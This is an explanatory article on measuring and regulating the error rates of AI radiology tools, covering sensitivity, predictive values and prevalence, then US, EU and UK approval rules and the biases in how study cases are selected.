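# Safety assurance for AI diagnostic tools in radiology: sensitivity, prevalence and acceptable error rates

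## How an AI reading tool is used and how its errors are counted

Radiology is the diagnosis of disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans and mammograms (the breast X-rays used in screening). An AI reading tool is software that analyses these images. It can mark a suspicious spot, warn that a scan may show a bleed, or sometimes write a whole report. Safety assurance means collecting evidence that the tool's errors are rare enough, and their consequences mild enough, for the hospital's intended use.

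A tool can miss disease or flag disease in a healthy patient. How much each error matters depends on how the hospital uses the tool. How often each occurs depends partly on who the patients are, so a claim like "95% accurate" is not very informative by itself.

### From scan to flag

The tool scores each digital image for how likely the condition is. The manufacturer or the hospital sets an alert threshold, and the tool flags every scan that scores above it. *Explore AI Diagnostic Performance*, an online tutorial for clinicians by Ravi, Youssef and colleagues, uses the example of a chest X-ray tool for pneumonia. With the threshold at 50%, the tool catches 25 of 30 patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags 10 of 70 healthy ones. Lowering the threshold catches more of the 30 but also flags more of the 70.

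Doctors may see only an AI tool's final result. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish hospital's use of RAPID ICH, a commercial tool for detecting intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. The CT scanner's images went to the tool automatically, and the tool returned suspicious slices to the image archive with a "suspected hemorrhage" label. A scan with no labelled slices counted as negative, so the doctor could not tell a scan just under the threshold from one nowhere near it.

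### What each error leads to

The eCFR, the online edition of United States federal regulations, defines several of these jobs separately. Some software only marks regions that may be abnormal, and the radiologist still reads the whole image. If the software leaves a tumour unmarked, the radiologist can still find it, so the miss does harm only if the missing mark makes them look less carefully. A mark on a harmless shadow takes up the radiologist's time. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* summarises one study of a brain-bleed tool in which the median reading took 1 minute 14 seconds longer when the tool had raised a false alarm and 1 minute 5 seconds longer when it had missed something.

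Other software rates how suspicious a lesion looks. A low rating on a cancer can lead a doctor to skip a biopsy the patient needs, and a high rating on a benign lump can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Some products both find and rate abnormalities, including fractures and tumours.

A triage tool moves suspicious scans up the reading queue. Under the US definition it removes no scans from the queue, so if the tool misses a brain bleed, a radiologist still reads the scan, but later than if the tool had flagged it. The patient waits the usual time, or somewhat longer if false alarms have moved ahead in the queue, and that delay may harm them. False alarms can also cause alert fatigue, in which doctors who have dismissed many false warnings start to dismiss true ones.

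Drafting tools write a report for the radiologist to edit and sign. South Korea's regulator approved one for chest X-rays in June 2026, as Kim reports in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (2026). A draft can omit a finding, which is a miss, or include one that is not in the image, which is a false alarm. *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* distinguishes these two kinds of error. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement, reports that its tool's drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, across 14 kinds of finding. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet cleared the tool. The drafts also omitted the other 37%, so a radiologist who relied on them would probably have missed those abnormalities too.

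An autonomous tool issues some results without a clinician reading the scan. The Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for such a tool in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026). The software reports clearly normal screening mammograms by itself and sends every other examination to at least one radiologist. If it clears a mammogram that shows a cancer, no radiologist reads the scan to catch the error, and the cancer may go undetected until the next screening round or until the woman notices symptoms. A false alarm does little harm because it sends a radiologist a scan that they would have read without the tool.

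### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Counting errors requires a reference standard, which is the method for deciding which patients truly have the condition. At the Danish hospital, two senior neuroradiologists labelled 844 emergency head scans, agreed on 842 and settled the other two by discussion. The tool's results fall into four groups when compared with those labels.

| | Bleed present | No bleed |
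|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged the scan | 55 true positives (TP) | 203 false positives (FP), or false alarms |
| Tool did not flag the scan | 8 false negatives (FN), or misses | 578 true negatives (TN) |

Every standard measure is a ratio of these numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Danish result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of examined patients who have the condition | (TP + FN) / all | 63/844 = 7.5% |
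| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 55/63 = 87.3% |
| Miss rate | Share of patients with the condition whom the tool fails to flag | FN / (TP + FN), or 1 − sensitivity | 8/63 = 12.7% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 578/781 = 74.0% |
| False-positive rate | Share of patients without the condition whom the tool flags | FP / (TN + FP), or 1 − specificity | 203/781 = 26.0% |
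| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged patients who have the condition | TP / (TP + FP) | 55/258 = 21.3% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition | TN / (TN + FN) | 578/586 = 98.6% |

(These results belong to an old version of RAPID ICH, run on scans from 2021. For version 3.0, the FDA clearance lists a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 100%.)

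Sensitivity and specificity start from patients whose true condition is known. A doctor on shift is in the reverse position: they have the flag and want to know about the patient, which is what PPV and NPV describe. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formulas that lead from one pair to the other. Both need the prevalence:

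PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

NPV = [specificity × (1 − prevalence)] / [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)]

The PPV formula divides the share of all scans that are true positives by the share that the tool flags, rightly or wrongly. The NPV formula divides the share that are true negatives by the share that the tool does not flag.

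All these numbers are for a single threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, with one point for each possible threshold. Monaghan and colleagues give an example from outside radiology, a prostate cancer test that divides the level of a protein in the blood by the size of the prostate. With the threshold at 0.15, sensitivity is 72% and the false-positive rate is 43%. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 raises them to 98% and 84%. At 0.05, the test detects 99.6% of the cancers but also flags 97% of the men without cancer.

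The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the whole plot in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means guessing. But a hospital runs its tool at one point on the curve, and the AUC alone does not show how many bleeds the tool misses at that point.

### One tool at three prevalences

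Suppose a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. These figures are close to those of real products, for which *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites sensitivities of 92% to 98.1% and specificities of 89.7% to 96% from clinical use.

A hospital runs the tool on 10,000 scans. If the prevalence is 1%, 100 of the scans show a bleed, and the tool catches 95 and misses 5. It wrongly flags 990, or a tenth, of the 9,900 scans without a bleed. The PPV is therefore 95 / (95 + 990), about 9%, and the NPV is 8,910 / (8,910 + 5), about 99.9%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

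| Prevalence | Scans with a bleed | Caught | Missed cases | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 5 | 990 | about 9% | about 99.9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 900 | about 51% | about 99.4% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 2,850 | 150 | 700 | about 80% | about 97.7% |

The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, although in practice sensitivity can change with prevalence. Its range of prevalences is realistic. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, 9.6% of patients with minor head trauma had a bleed, compared with 38.4% of those with major trauma. On the same day, one emergency department can therefore see a group with a prevalence close to that in the middle row and another with a prevalence higher than in the bottom row.

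Flags are much less reliable for the doctor who receives them when prevalence is low. At 1% prevalence there are more than ten false alarms for each true one. If each takes the extra 74 seconds mentioned above, the 990 false alarms take up about 20 hours of radiologists' time. Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they pooled published studies in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, with a PPV of 49.6% in low-prevalence emergency departments and, for the best systems, 89.1% among high-risk trauma patients.

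NPV is easier to misread because it looks excellent in almost any setting. On 10,000 scans at 1% prevalence, software that never flags anything would miss all 100 bleeds but still have an NPV of 99%, because 9,900 of its 10,000 unflagged scans are free of bleeding. Its NPV would be 90% at 10% prevalence and 70% at 30%. An NPV is informative only when compared with that baseline, which is one minus the prevalence. The hypothetical tool does well by that comparison at 1% prevalence, with a bleed in roughly one of every 1,800 unflagged scans, versus one in 100 for software that never flags anything.

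Alhasan and colleagues say an NPV above 98% in typical emergency departments supports giving unflagged scans lower priority. Their pooled figures for commercial systems give this some weight. At 10% prevalence, a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 95.1% give an NPV of about 98.8%, well above the 90% baseline. But these systems also miss about one bleed in ten, which can't be seen from the NPV alone. The problem is clearer in the Danish study, where Antulov and colleagues also had a first-year radiology trainee read the scans. They call the tool's NPV of 98.6% comparable to the trainee's 99.6%, but the tool missed eight bleeds and the trainee missed three.

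Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, has the same weakness. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) gives it as sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence). At 1% prevalence, the hypothetical tool scores about 90% and the software that flags nothing scores 99%.

Grunau and Linn also point out that in many studies the researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include, so the prevalence is artificial. Two earlier tests of RAPID ICH used collections in which 52% of the scans showed a bleed. The hypothetical tool would have a PPV of 91% on such a collection, but a much lower PPV in a hospital with a prevalence of 10%.

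### Misses among the diseased and misses per 1,000 scans

The hypothetical tool's miss rate is 5% in every row of the table. Its missed cases per 1,000 scans are 0.5, 5 and 15. The two are linked by a short formula:

missed cases per 1,000 scans = 1,000 × prevalence × miss rate

The miss rate is the share of bleeds that the tool fails to detect. A hospital can use the number of missed bleeds per 1,000 scans to estimate how many of its patients will have a bleed missed, but that number can look reassuringly small just because most of the people scanned have no bleed.

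Published error rates may be a share of abnormal studies or of all studies, and papers often don't make clear which. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, quote an error rate of 33% for radiologists reading abnormal films and about 4% in ordinary practice, which includes normal studies. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives similar figures of 30% in retrospective studies and 3–5% in daily practice. A normal scan contains nothing to miss, so the gap doesn't mean that radiologists are eight times more careful at work than in experiments. If every error were a miss, a 33% miss rate would produce a 4% error rate at a prevalence of about 12%. The real 4% includes false alarms and comes from different radiologists and films, so this calculation shows only that both figures can be true.

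The gap also appears within single studies. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* reports 67 missed findings in 1,006 X-rays, or 6.7%. Only 41% of those X-rays were abnormal, so the missed findings equal roughly 16% of the abnormal X-rays.

Comparisons between software and people easily go wrong when one error rate is counted per bleed and the other per scan. RAPID ICH missed 12.7% of the bleeds at the Danish hospital. Antulov and colleagues also cite two studies of trainees reading head scans after hours, in which errors about bleeding affected 0.4% and 0.6% of all scans. Comparing 12.7% with 0.4% makes the tool look about thirty times worse. Counted per scan, its eight misses in 844 scans give a rate of 0.95%, about twice the trainees' rates, and this comparison still assumes that bleeds were equally common in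 all three places. A vendor could make the opposite mistake by comparing the tool's 0.95% per scan with the radiologists' 33%.

Figures for AI-drafted reports can have yet another denominator. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of nine studies that found hallucinations (invented content) in 44%, misdiagnoses in 55% and missing clinical details in 66%. Those percentages match four, five and six studies out of nine, so they appear to count the studies in which each problem occurred. If so, they don't give an error rate per report.

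Breast screening programmes usually publish the number of cancers found per 1,000 women, which doesn't include missed cancers. In PRAIM, a large German study of radiologists who could choose to read with Vara's software, the rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without, The Next Web reports. This rate equals 1,000 × prevalence × sensitivity, so sensitivity can't be calculated from it without knowing the prevalence. A rate of 6.7 would mean a sensitivity of 96% if 7 women in every 1,000 had a cancer, but 67% if 10 did.

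## What regulators ask for before a tool may be sold

A company usually has to submit accuracy figures for review before it can sell an AI reading tool. In the United States, the FDA reviews them. In the European Union, the manufacturer pays a certification body to review them, and Great Britain largely accepts the European result. None of these systems requires every tool to meet the same level of accuracy.

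### The 510(k) route

US law sorts medical devices into three classes (Federal Register, 2025). Class I devices only have to follow general rules. Class II devices must also meet "special controls", which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III is for devices whose risks the FDA can't manage with general rules or special controls, and each needs its own premarket approval. Software that detects, diagnoses or triages findings on scans is in class II.

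Most of this software reaches the market through a 510(k) notification, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company may not sell the device until the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a legally marketed device that did not need premarket approval. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any difference in technology must not make it less safe or effective or raise new kinds of safety question. The maker of a new brain-bleed triage tool can therefore compare it with an existing one, and usually doesn't have to show that either tool helps patients live longer. If no suitable predicate exists, the company can ask for a "De Novo" classification. The FDA then defines a new device type with its own special controls, and later products can use the first one as their predicate.

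At least 255 radiology AI devices cleared the 510(k) process in 2025, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Software built from newer kinds of model can also go through this process. In *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, Hall (2026) reports the clearance of software that helps to find and locate lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other chest abnormalities. It is built from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks.

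### The special controls

Four rules in the eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* cover the jobs described earlier. They differ mainly in what the manufacturer has to prove about the tool in use.

| Rule | What the software does | What the manufacturer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 892.2060 | Rates how suspicious a lesion looks | Readers perform better with the tool |
| 21 CFR 892.2070 | Marks regions that may be abnormal | Readers perform better with the tool |
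| 21 CFR 892.2080 | Alerts clinicians to urgent scans | Triage works, for example because clinicians review urgent scans sooner |
| 21 CFR 892.2090 | Finds abnormalities and characterises them | Readers detect or diagnose better with the tool |

All four also require standalone results, which compare the software's output with the reference standard, without a radiologist's input. The manufacturer must fix the test methods and datasets in advance so that it can't choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results. For the three types that assist a reader, the rules list suitable measures, including sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and the ROC curve.

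The rule for combined detection and diagnosis software is the most detailed. The readers in the manufacturer's study must match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience, so a company can't test its tool with breast specialists and sell it to general radiologists on that evidence. If the software points to a location, the company must test whether the location is right. The test patients must be typical of those the tool will serve, and the company may add cases only to get enough from important subgroups.

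All four rules require enough cases from those subgroups to estimate the tool's performance in each one, with a confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the test result reasonably well). The subgroups include patients with other diseases and images made in different ways, such as on different scanners. If a tool catches 19 of 20 bleeds in one subgroup, its measured sensitivity is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. With 190 of 200, the interval narrows to about 91–98%. An overall figure can hide poor performance in one group of patients, and a subgroup figure from a handful of cases wouldn't reveal it reliably.

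The label must describe the intended patients and users, compatible scanners, and situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality. It must also summarise the performance tests, with results broken down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. For triage software, the summary must include the algorithm's accuracy and its effect on waiting times.

None of the four rules sets a minimum sensitivity. Three of them require an improvement without specifying its size. Suppose radiologists catch 70 of 100 cancers unaided and 75 with the tool. If the study is large enough to rule out chance, that is an improvement, although they still miss a quarter of the cancers. Under the triage rule, a tool that misses one bleed in eight could still shorten the wait for the other seven. The FDA applies numerical pass marks to some individual devices, and comparison with a predicate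 already on sale discourages companies from submitting something much worse. But a buyer can't infer a particular miss rate from 510(k) clearance alone.

### The petition to skip some reviews

Harrison.ai, whose report-drafting tool was described earlier, asked the FDA in October 2025 to exempt some products under all four rules from the 510(k) requirement. The FDA would no longer have checked the evidence for those products before sale. To qualify, a manufacturer of triage software would have needed at least one earlier clearance for triage software, and a manufacturer of any of the other three types would have needed at least one for any of those three. The existing special controls would have stayed in force, and manufacturers would also have had to monitor their products after sale and sell only to sites that trained their users.

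In its blog post *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai bases its case on the number of things a radiologist looks for in one image. It says that doctors outside the US use software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings, whereas its nine US clearances cover 13 chest X-ray and brain CT indications. It puts AI's share of US diagnostic radiology tasks at about 1% and cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. If those numbers are right, slow clearance means that some diseases are not found in time. However, the numbers don't measure how accurate the additional findings would be, which is what a 510(k) review examines.

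The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026. By law, the petition would have succeeded automatically if the agency had not answered within 180 days. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency argued that the exemption was against the public interest and that the FDA had no legal power to grant it.

As Carey describes it, the FDA refused the petition largely because an earlier clearance shows that one device met the standard, but doesn't show that the company would test the next one properly. A detection tool and a tool that scores a lesion chosen by the user need different tests, and each new condition needs its own data and its own way of establishing who is ill. The petition would also have let each manufacturer judge its product's risks and choose a monitoring plan to match, but it gave the FDA no way to evaluate those plans.

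The agency supported this with its own experience. Over several years it had put every 510(k) submission under one product code on hold, stopping the review until the company supplied more information. Carey reports that the reasons in each case included deficiencies in the performance testing or its results, and that many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software. Harrison.ai, describing the same letter, attributes "most" of the holds to testing deficiencies. It also draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that if experienced manufacturers all fail to satisfy the reviewers at first, the reviewers may be asking for the wrong things. The hold rate doesn't show which conclusion is right. It would help to know how often the additional information revealed that a tool performed worse than its maker had claimed, and how often it only filled a gap in the paperwork.

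The FDA's other main reason concerns errors that users can't see. One factor it considers for an exemption is whether users would readily notice a change that made the device less safe before it did harm. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would, because they look at the images themselves. The FDA replied that the patient's true condition is often unknown when the software gives its answer. If a tool marks a suspicious area on a screening mammogram, the doctor often can't tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy. Missed cancers are even harder to notice, since an unmarked mammogram looks the same whether the tool is right or wrong. This seems to me the stronger of the FDA's two arguments, because it holds even for a company that tests its products well.

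Most of the roughly 45 public comments opposed the petition, including one from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026). The RSNA warned that radiology AI can miss a finding or rank a scan wrongly with no visible malfunction. It also said that a model that works at one hospital may do much worse at another, and that many practices already find this when they test products on their own patients.

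The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, neither endorsed nor opposed the exemption but listed conditions for granting it. Its conditions included that a clearance for software that reads flat chest X-rays should not exempt software that reads three-dimensional chest CT, and that manufacturers should be required to join an independent national registry that compares performance between hospitals. The College also reported its members' concern that the work of checking tools would move to hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for it. Small practices would probably have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

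Harrison.ai wants standalone tests to replace reader studies as the main evidence, because reader studies are expensive and clinicians check the software's suggestions anyway. The College came close to the company's position on this point, suggesting that the FDA could consider the change for exempted devices if it limited their use to people qualified to interpret the images on their own. But a reader study can at least measure whether qualified readers catch the software's errors, and a standalone test can't.

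### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA pointed Harrison.ai to an existing alternative, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a plan, the manufacturer uses its original submission to describe future changes, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA clears the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. For example, it could retrain a tool on images from a new scanner and release the update only if sensitivity stays above an agreed level.

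In June 2026 the FDA added a rule, 21 CFR 892.2055, for one type of software with such a plan. It covers tools that take measurements from images or outline organs, not the detection and triage tools above, but it shows what a plan involves. The manufacturer must document the planned modifications, their risks and the methods for validating them. The label must state that a plan exists, give the version history and current performance, and explain how users will learn of changes. A hospital needs that information because a sensitivity measured on one version may not hold for the next.

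Harrison.ai says these plans don't solve its problem, since the evidence needed for each additional finding stays the same. RSNA wants the FDA to make the plans compulsory and to let hospitals as well as vendors report when a tool doesn't perform as expected. It argues that a hospital may run several vendors' tools at once, and no single vendor can see how the tools interact.

### Generative AI and the "competency" idea

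The special controls assume software with a limited set of outputs, such as a flag or a score, but a tool that writes reports can word the same finding in many ways. MedTech Dive quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. The boundary is not entirely clear. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts one cleared in December 2025, a non-radiology product in which a language model handles the conversation and fixed rules make the medical decisions.

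In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might assess such devices, and invited comments until October 19. According to the agency's web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy.

The paper grades risk on two scales. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving general information to directing someone to act, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A draft chest X-ray report that a radiologist must sign would probably rank lower on the first scale than a report sent straight to the patient's doctor. Both could rank high on the second, because either might omit a collapsed lung.

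For testing before sale, the FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" modelled on how doctors qualify. Examiners can't put every possible patient in front of a medical student, so they test a sample of knowledge and skills, then supervise the new doctor in practice. The equivalent for software would have two stages:

- **Benchmarking** would test the finished product, set up as customers will use it, on standard sets of tasks. Innolitics lists ten areas, among them recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, giving consistent answers on repeated runs and performing equally well in different groups of patients.
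- **Clinical confirmation** would then use more realistic conditions. The options run from old patient records, through "shadow" use in which the software processes real cases but clinicians don't see its output, to a prospective study. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

The result depends heavily on whom the FDA compares the software with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) gives two possibilities from the paper, a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care and "a median clinician in practice". The panel is likely to be the harder test, because several experts together usually notice things that one of them misses. Error rates on abnormal films are around 30%, as mentioned earlier, so software could match a median radiologist and still miss many findings.

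In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist at a law firm, doubts that the approach is as new as it sounds and considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be essentially the verification and validation that manufacturers already do. Lenz's more serious criticism is that the paper proposing the approach doesn't explain how a manufacturer should specify what a generative device should produce. Without that specification, there is no basis for setting a pass mark.

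The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to manufacturers, strongly favours this because a study before launch tests one version on one population, while monitoring continues to find failures. That is true, but patients are exposed to those failures before monitoring finds them. The monitoring would also have to be much better than it is now. The American College of Radiology says that radiologists who disagree with an AI result rarely report it to the FDA's database of device problems and instead write the correct finding in their own report.

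Lawyers have raised two kinds of objection. One concerns the FDA's powers, which the paper expressly leaves aside. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit the existing process but that those for monitoring may need new legislation. The other concerns the states, which license doctors in the US. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster (2026), points out that if the FDA assesses software as though it were a clinician, a state could decide that the software is practising medicine and regulate it too. This would probably matter most for autonomous tools, since a licensed radiologist still signs a report that software has only drafted.

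Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't match levels of risk to amounts of evidence or to the three existing device classes. Manufacturers may wait some time for these answers. The law firm says the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.

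### What a breakthrough designation means

Several report-drafting tools have a "breakthrough device designation", which is not the same as approval. Aidoc received one in June 2026 for First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The tool is meant to cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). A subsidiary of Radiology Partners has the designation for a similar product, and Harrison.ai announced its own in November.

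To grant the designation, the FDA must reasonably expect that the device could improve the treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. The device must also meet a second criterion, such as using breakthrough technology or having no approved alternative. The company then gets more contact with FDA staff while it plans its studies, and priority when it applies. The designation doesn't allow the company to sell the device, which must still meet the legal standard for safety and effectiveness. It therefore doesn't confirm the accuracy figures in a company's announcement, such as Harrison.ai's 63%.

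### The European Union

A medical device needs a CE mark before a company can sell it in the EU. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into four classes by increasing risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A strict reading would put much emergency radiology software in class III, but many radiology tools hold class IIa or IIb certificates.

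For class IIa and above, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews technical documents, including the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's case that the device works in patients. Under EU guidance for software, the manufacturer has to show that the output relates to the medical condition in question, that the software produces the output accurately and reliably from the input, and that the output is clinically useful in the intended patients. Sensitivity and specificity are part of this evidence.

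Under the Regulation, the manufacturer specifies and justifies how much clinical evidence is enough, and the notified body accepts or rejects that justification. Neither the Regulation nor the US rules set a minimum sensitivity, but the US rules list separate tests for triage software and for software that marks lesions. The Regulation has no such lists, so it doesn't automatically require proof that readers improve. This flexibility may partly explain why tools covering many findings reached European hospitals sooner. It also makes a CE mark harder to interpret, because two notified bodies could accept different kinds of study for similar products. Vara obtained its certificate for reporting normal mammograms under this system.

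The EU's AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI in any medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. This covers most radiology AI. The manufacturer will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep logs, and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The instructions will have to state the tool's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. For medical devices, the EU has deferred these duties from August 2027 to August 2028. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main check.

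### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain's own rules derive from older EU directives and place some diagnostic software in the lowest class, for which manufacturers certify their own products. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices, so a European certificate is often enough to sell a tool there. The MHRA has proposed to continue accepting CE-marked devices indefinitely. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

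The MHRA's stronger requirements for monitoring devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. The agency also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work through the problems of particular AI products. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on whether the National Health Service should use a tool, which is a separate decision from whether it may be sold. NICE has sometimes found the evidence for CE-marked products insufficient. In 2023 it recommended more research before the health service adopted AI for finding suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays of patients referred by their general practitioners. In January 2025 it said that urgent care centres could use four named software products for detecting fractures while researchers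 collected more evidence. In both cases NICE considered benefit and cost as well as accuracy.

### What each system publishes about accuracy

| System | What anyone can look up | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 510(k) summary for most cleared devices, often with the size of the test set, sensitivity and specificity | Full study reports and the company's exchanges with reviewers |
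| European Union | Device and certificate details in the Eudamed database, and a summary of clinical performance for class III and implantable devices | The clinical evaluation and the notified body's assessment for class IIa and IIb software |
| Great Britain | The MHRA's register of manufacturers and devices, and NICE's evidence reviews for the products it assesses | The manufacturer's technical documents |

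The US system publishes the most about an ordinary radiology tool. The American College of Radiology calls 510(k) summaries the public's main source on how these devices perform, and bases its own online catalogue on them. Exempted devices would have had no summary, so the College asked for a public "model card" describing each one if the FDA granted the petition. In Europe, a hospital considering a class IIa tool generally has to rely on published studies or ask the vendor. The AI Act will require manufacturers to give buyers an accuracy statement with the instructions, but not to publish it.

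A hospital can at least compare a published figure with its own results. For RAPID ICH, the sensitivity reported in the clearance is well above what the Danish hospital measured with an older version. The difference could come from the software, the patients or how each study chose its cases, and a short summary may not contain enough detail to tell which.

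## Checking the cases behind a sensitivity figure

The same tool can catch 60% of the cases in one collection of scans and 90% in another. A reader with the full study can usually work out whether the cases made the tool look better or worse than it is. The checks below follow the order in which researchers build a study.

### Which patients the study included

The safest design includes consecutive patients, meaning everyone who had the scan for the intended reason during a set period. A quicker design takes known positives from the archive and adds some normal scans. The positives easiest to find in an archive are those a radiologist reported clearly. They tend to be obvious cases, so measured sensitivity comes out too high. Clean normal scans make measured specificity too high, because they contain little that the software could mistake for disease.

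A Danish study shows how much the second problem matters. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023) describes how researchers ran four commercial tools on chest X-rays taken in 2020 of 2,040 consecutive adults at four hospitals. About a third of the patients had at least one of three findings: airspace disease (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material, as in pneumonia), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) or pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The ranges below run from the worst tool to the best.

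| Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity on X-rays with at most one finding | Specificity on X-rays with four or more findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 72–91% | 85–96% | 27–69% |
| Pneumothorax | 63–90% | 99–100% | 96–99% |
| Pleural effusion | 62–95% | 95–100% | 65–92% |

On the most complicated X-rays, the worst tool reported airspace disease in nearly three-quarters of the patients who didn't have it. Radiologists missed about as many findings as the tools did but raised fewer false alarms. A test set with only healthy lungs as negatives would have hidden most of that difference.

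Sometimes the abstract makes it obvious that a study's cases were selected. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection on CTPA*, used scans from 50 patients who were all diagnosed with pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Without clot-free patients, the study can't show how often the tool would flag someone who has no clot. Patients may also have been selected before the researchers chose their cases. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026), 62.7% of the patients had a brain bleed because the hospital was a referral centre that scanned selectively. The paper warns that its predictive values may not apply where bleeds are rarer.

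Scans that the software failed to process also belong in the sensitivity calculation. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (2026) describes a hospital that used a tool to look for clots on CT scans ordered for other reasons. The tool didn't analyse 21.3% of the eligible scans. Its sensitivity was 65.6% on the scans it analysed and 60.0% on all eligible scans, which is the figure a hospital relying on the tool would experience.

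### How the study decided who was ill

The easiest reference standard to obtain is the radiologist's original report, but radiologists miss things too. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compared three brain-bleed tools with two radiologists on 3,902 consecutive emergency head scans in Stockholm. At least one tool flagged eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed, and Aidoc's tool found six of them. If the researchers had accepted the reports as the truth, they would have counted those six as false alarms.

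When radiologists' reports are used as the reference standard, cases the radiologists missed are left out of the sensitivity calculation. These cases are mostly subtle, and if the tool tends to miss them too, its sensitivity looks too high. Reports can also make sensitivity look too low, because radiologists call some harmless shadows suspicious and a tool that ignores them is counted as having missed a case.

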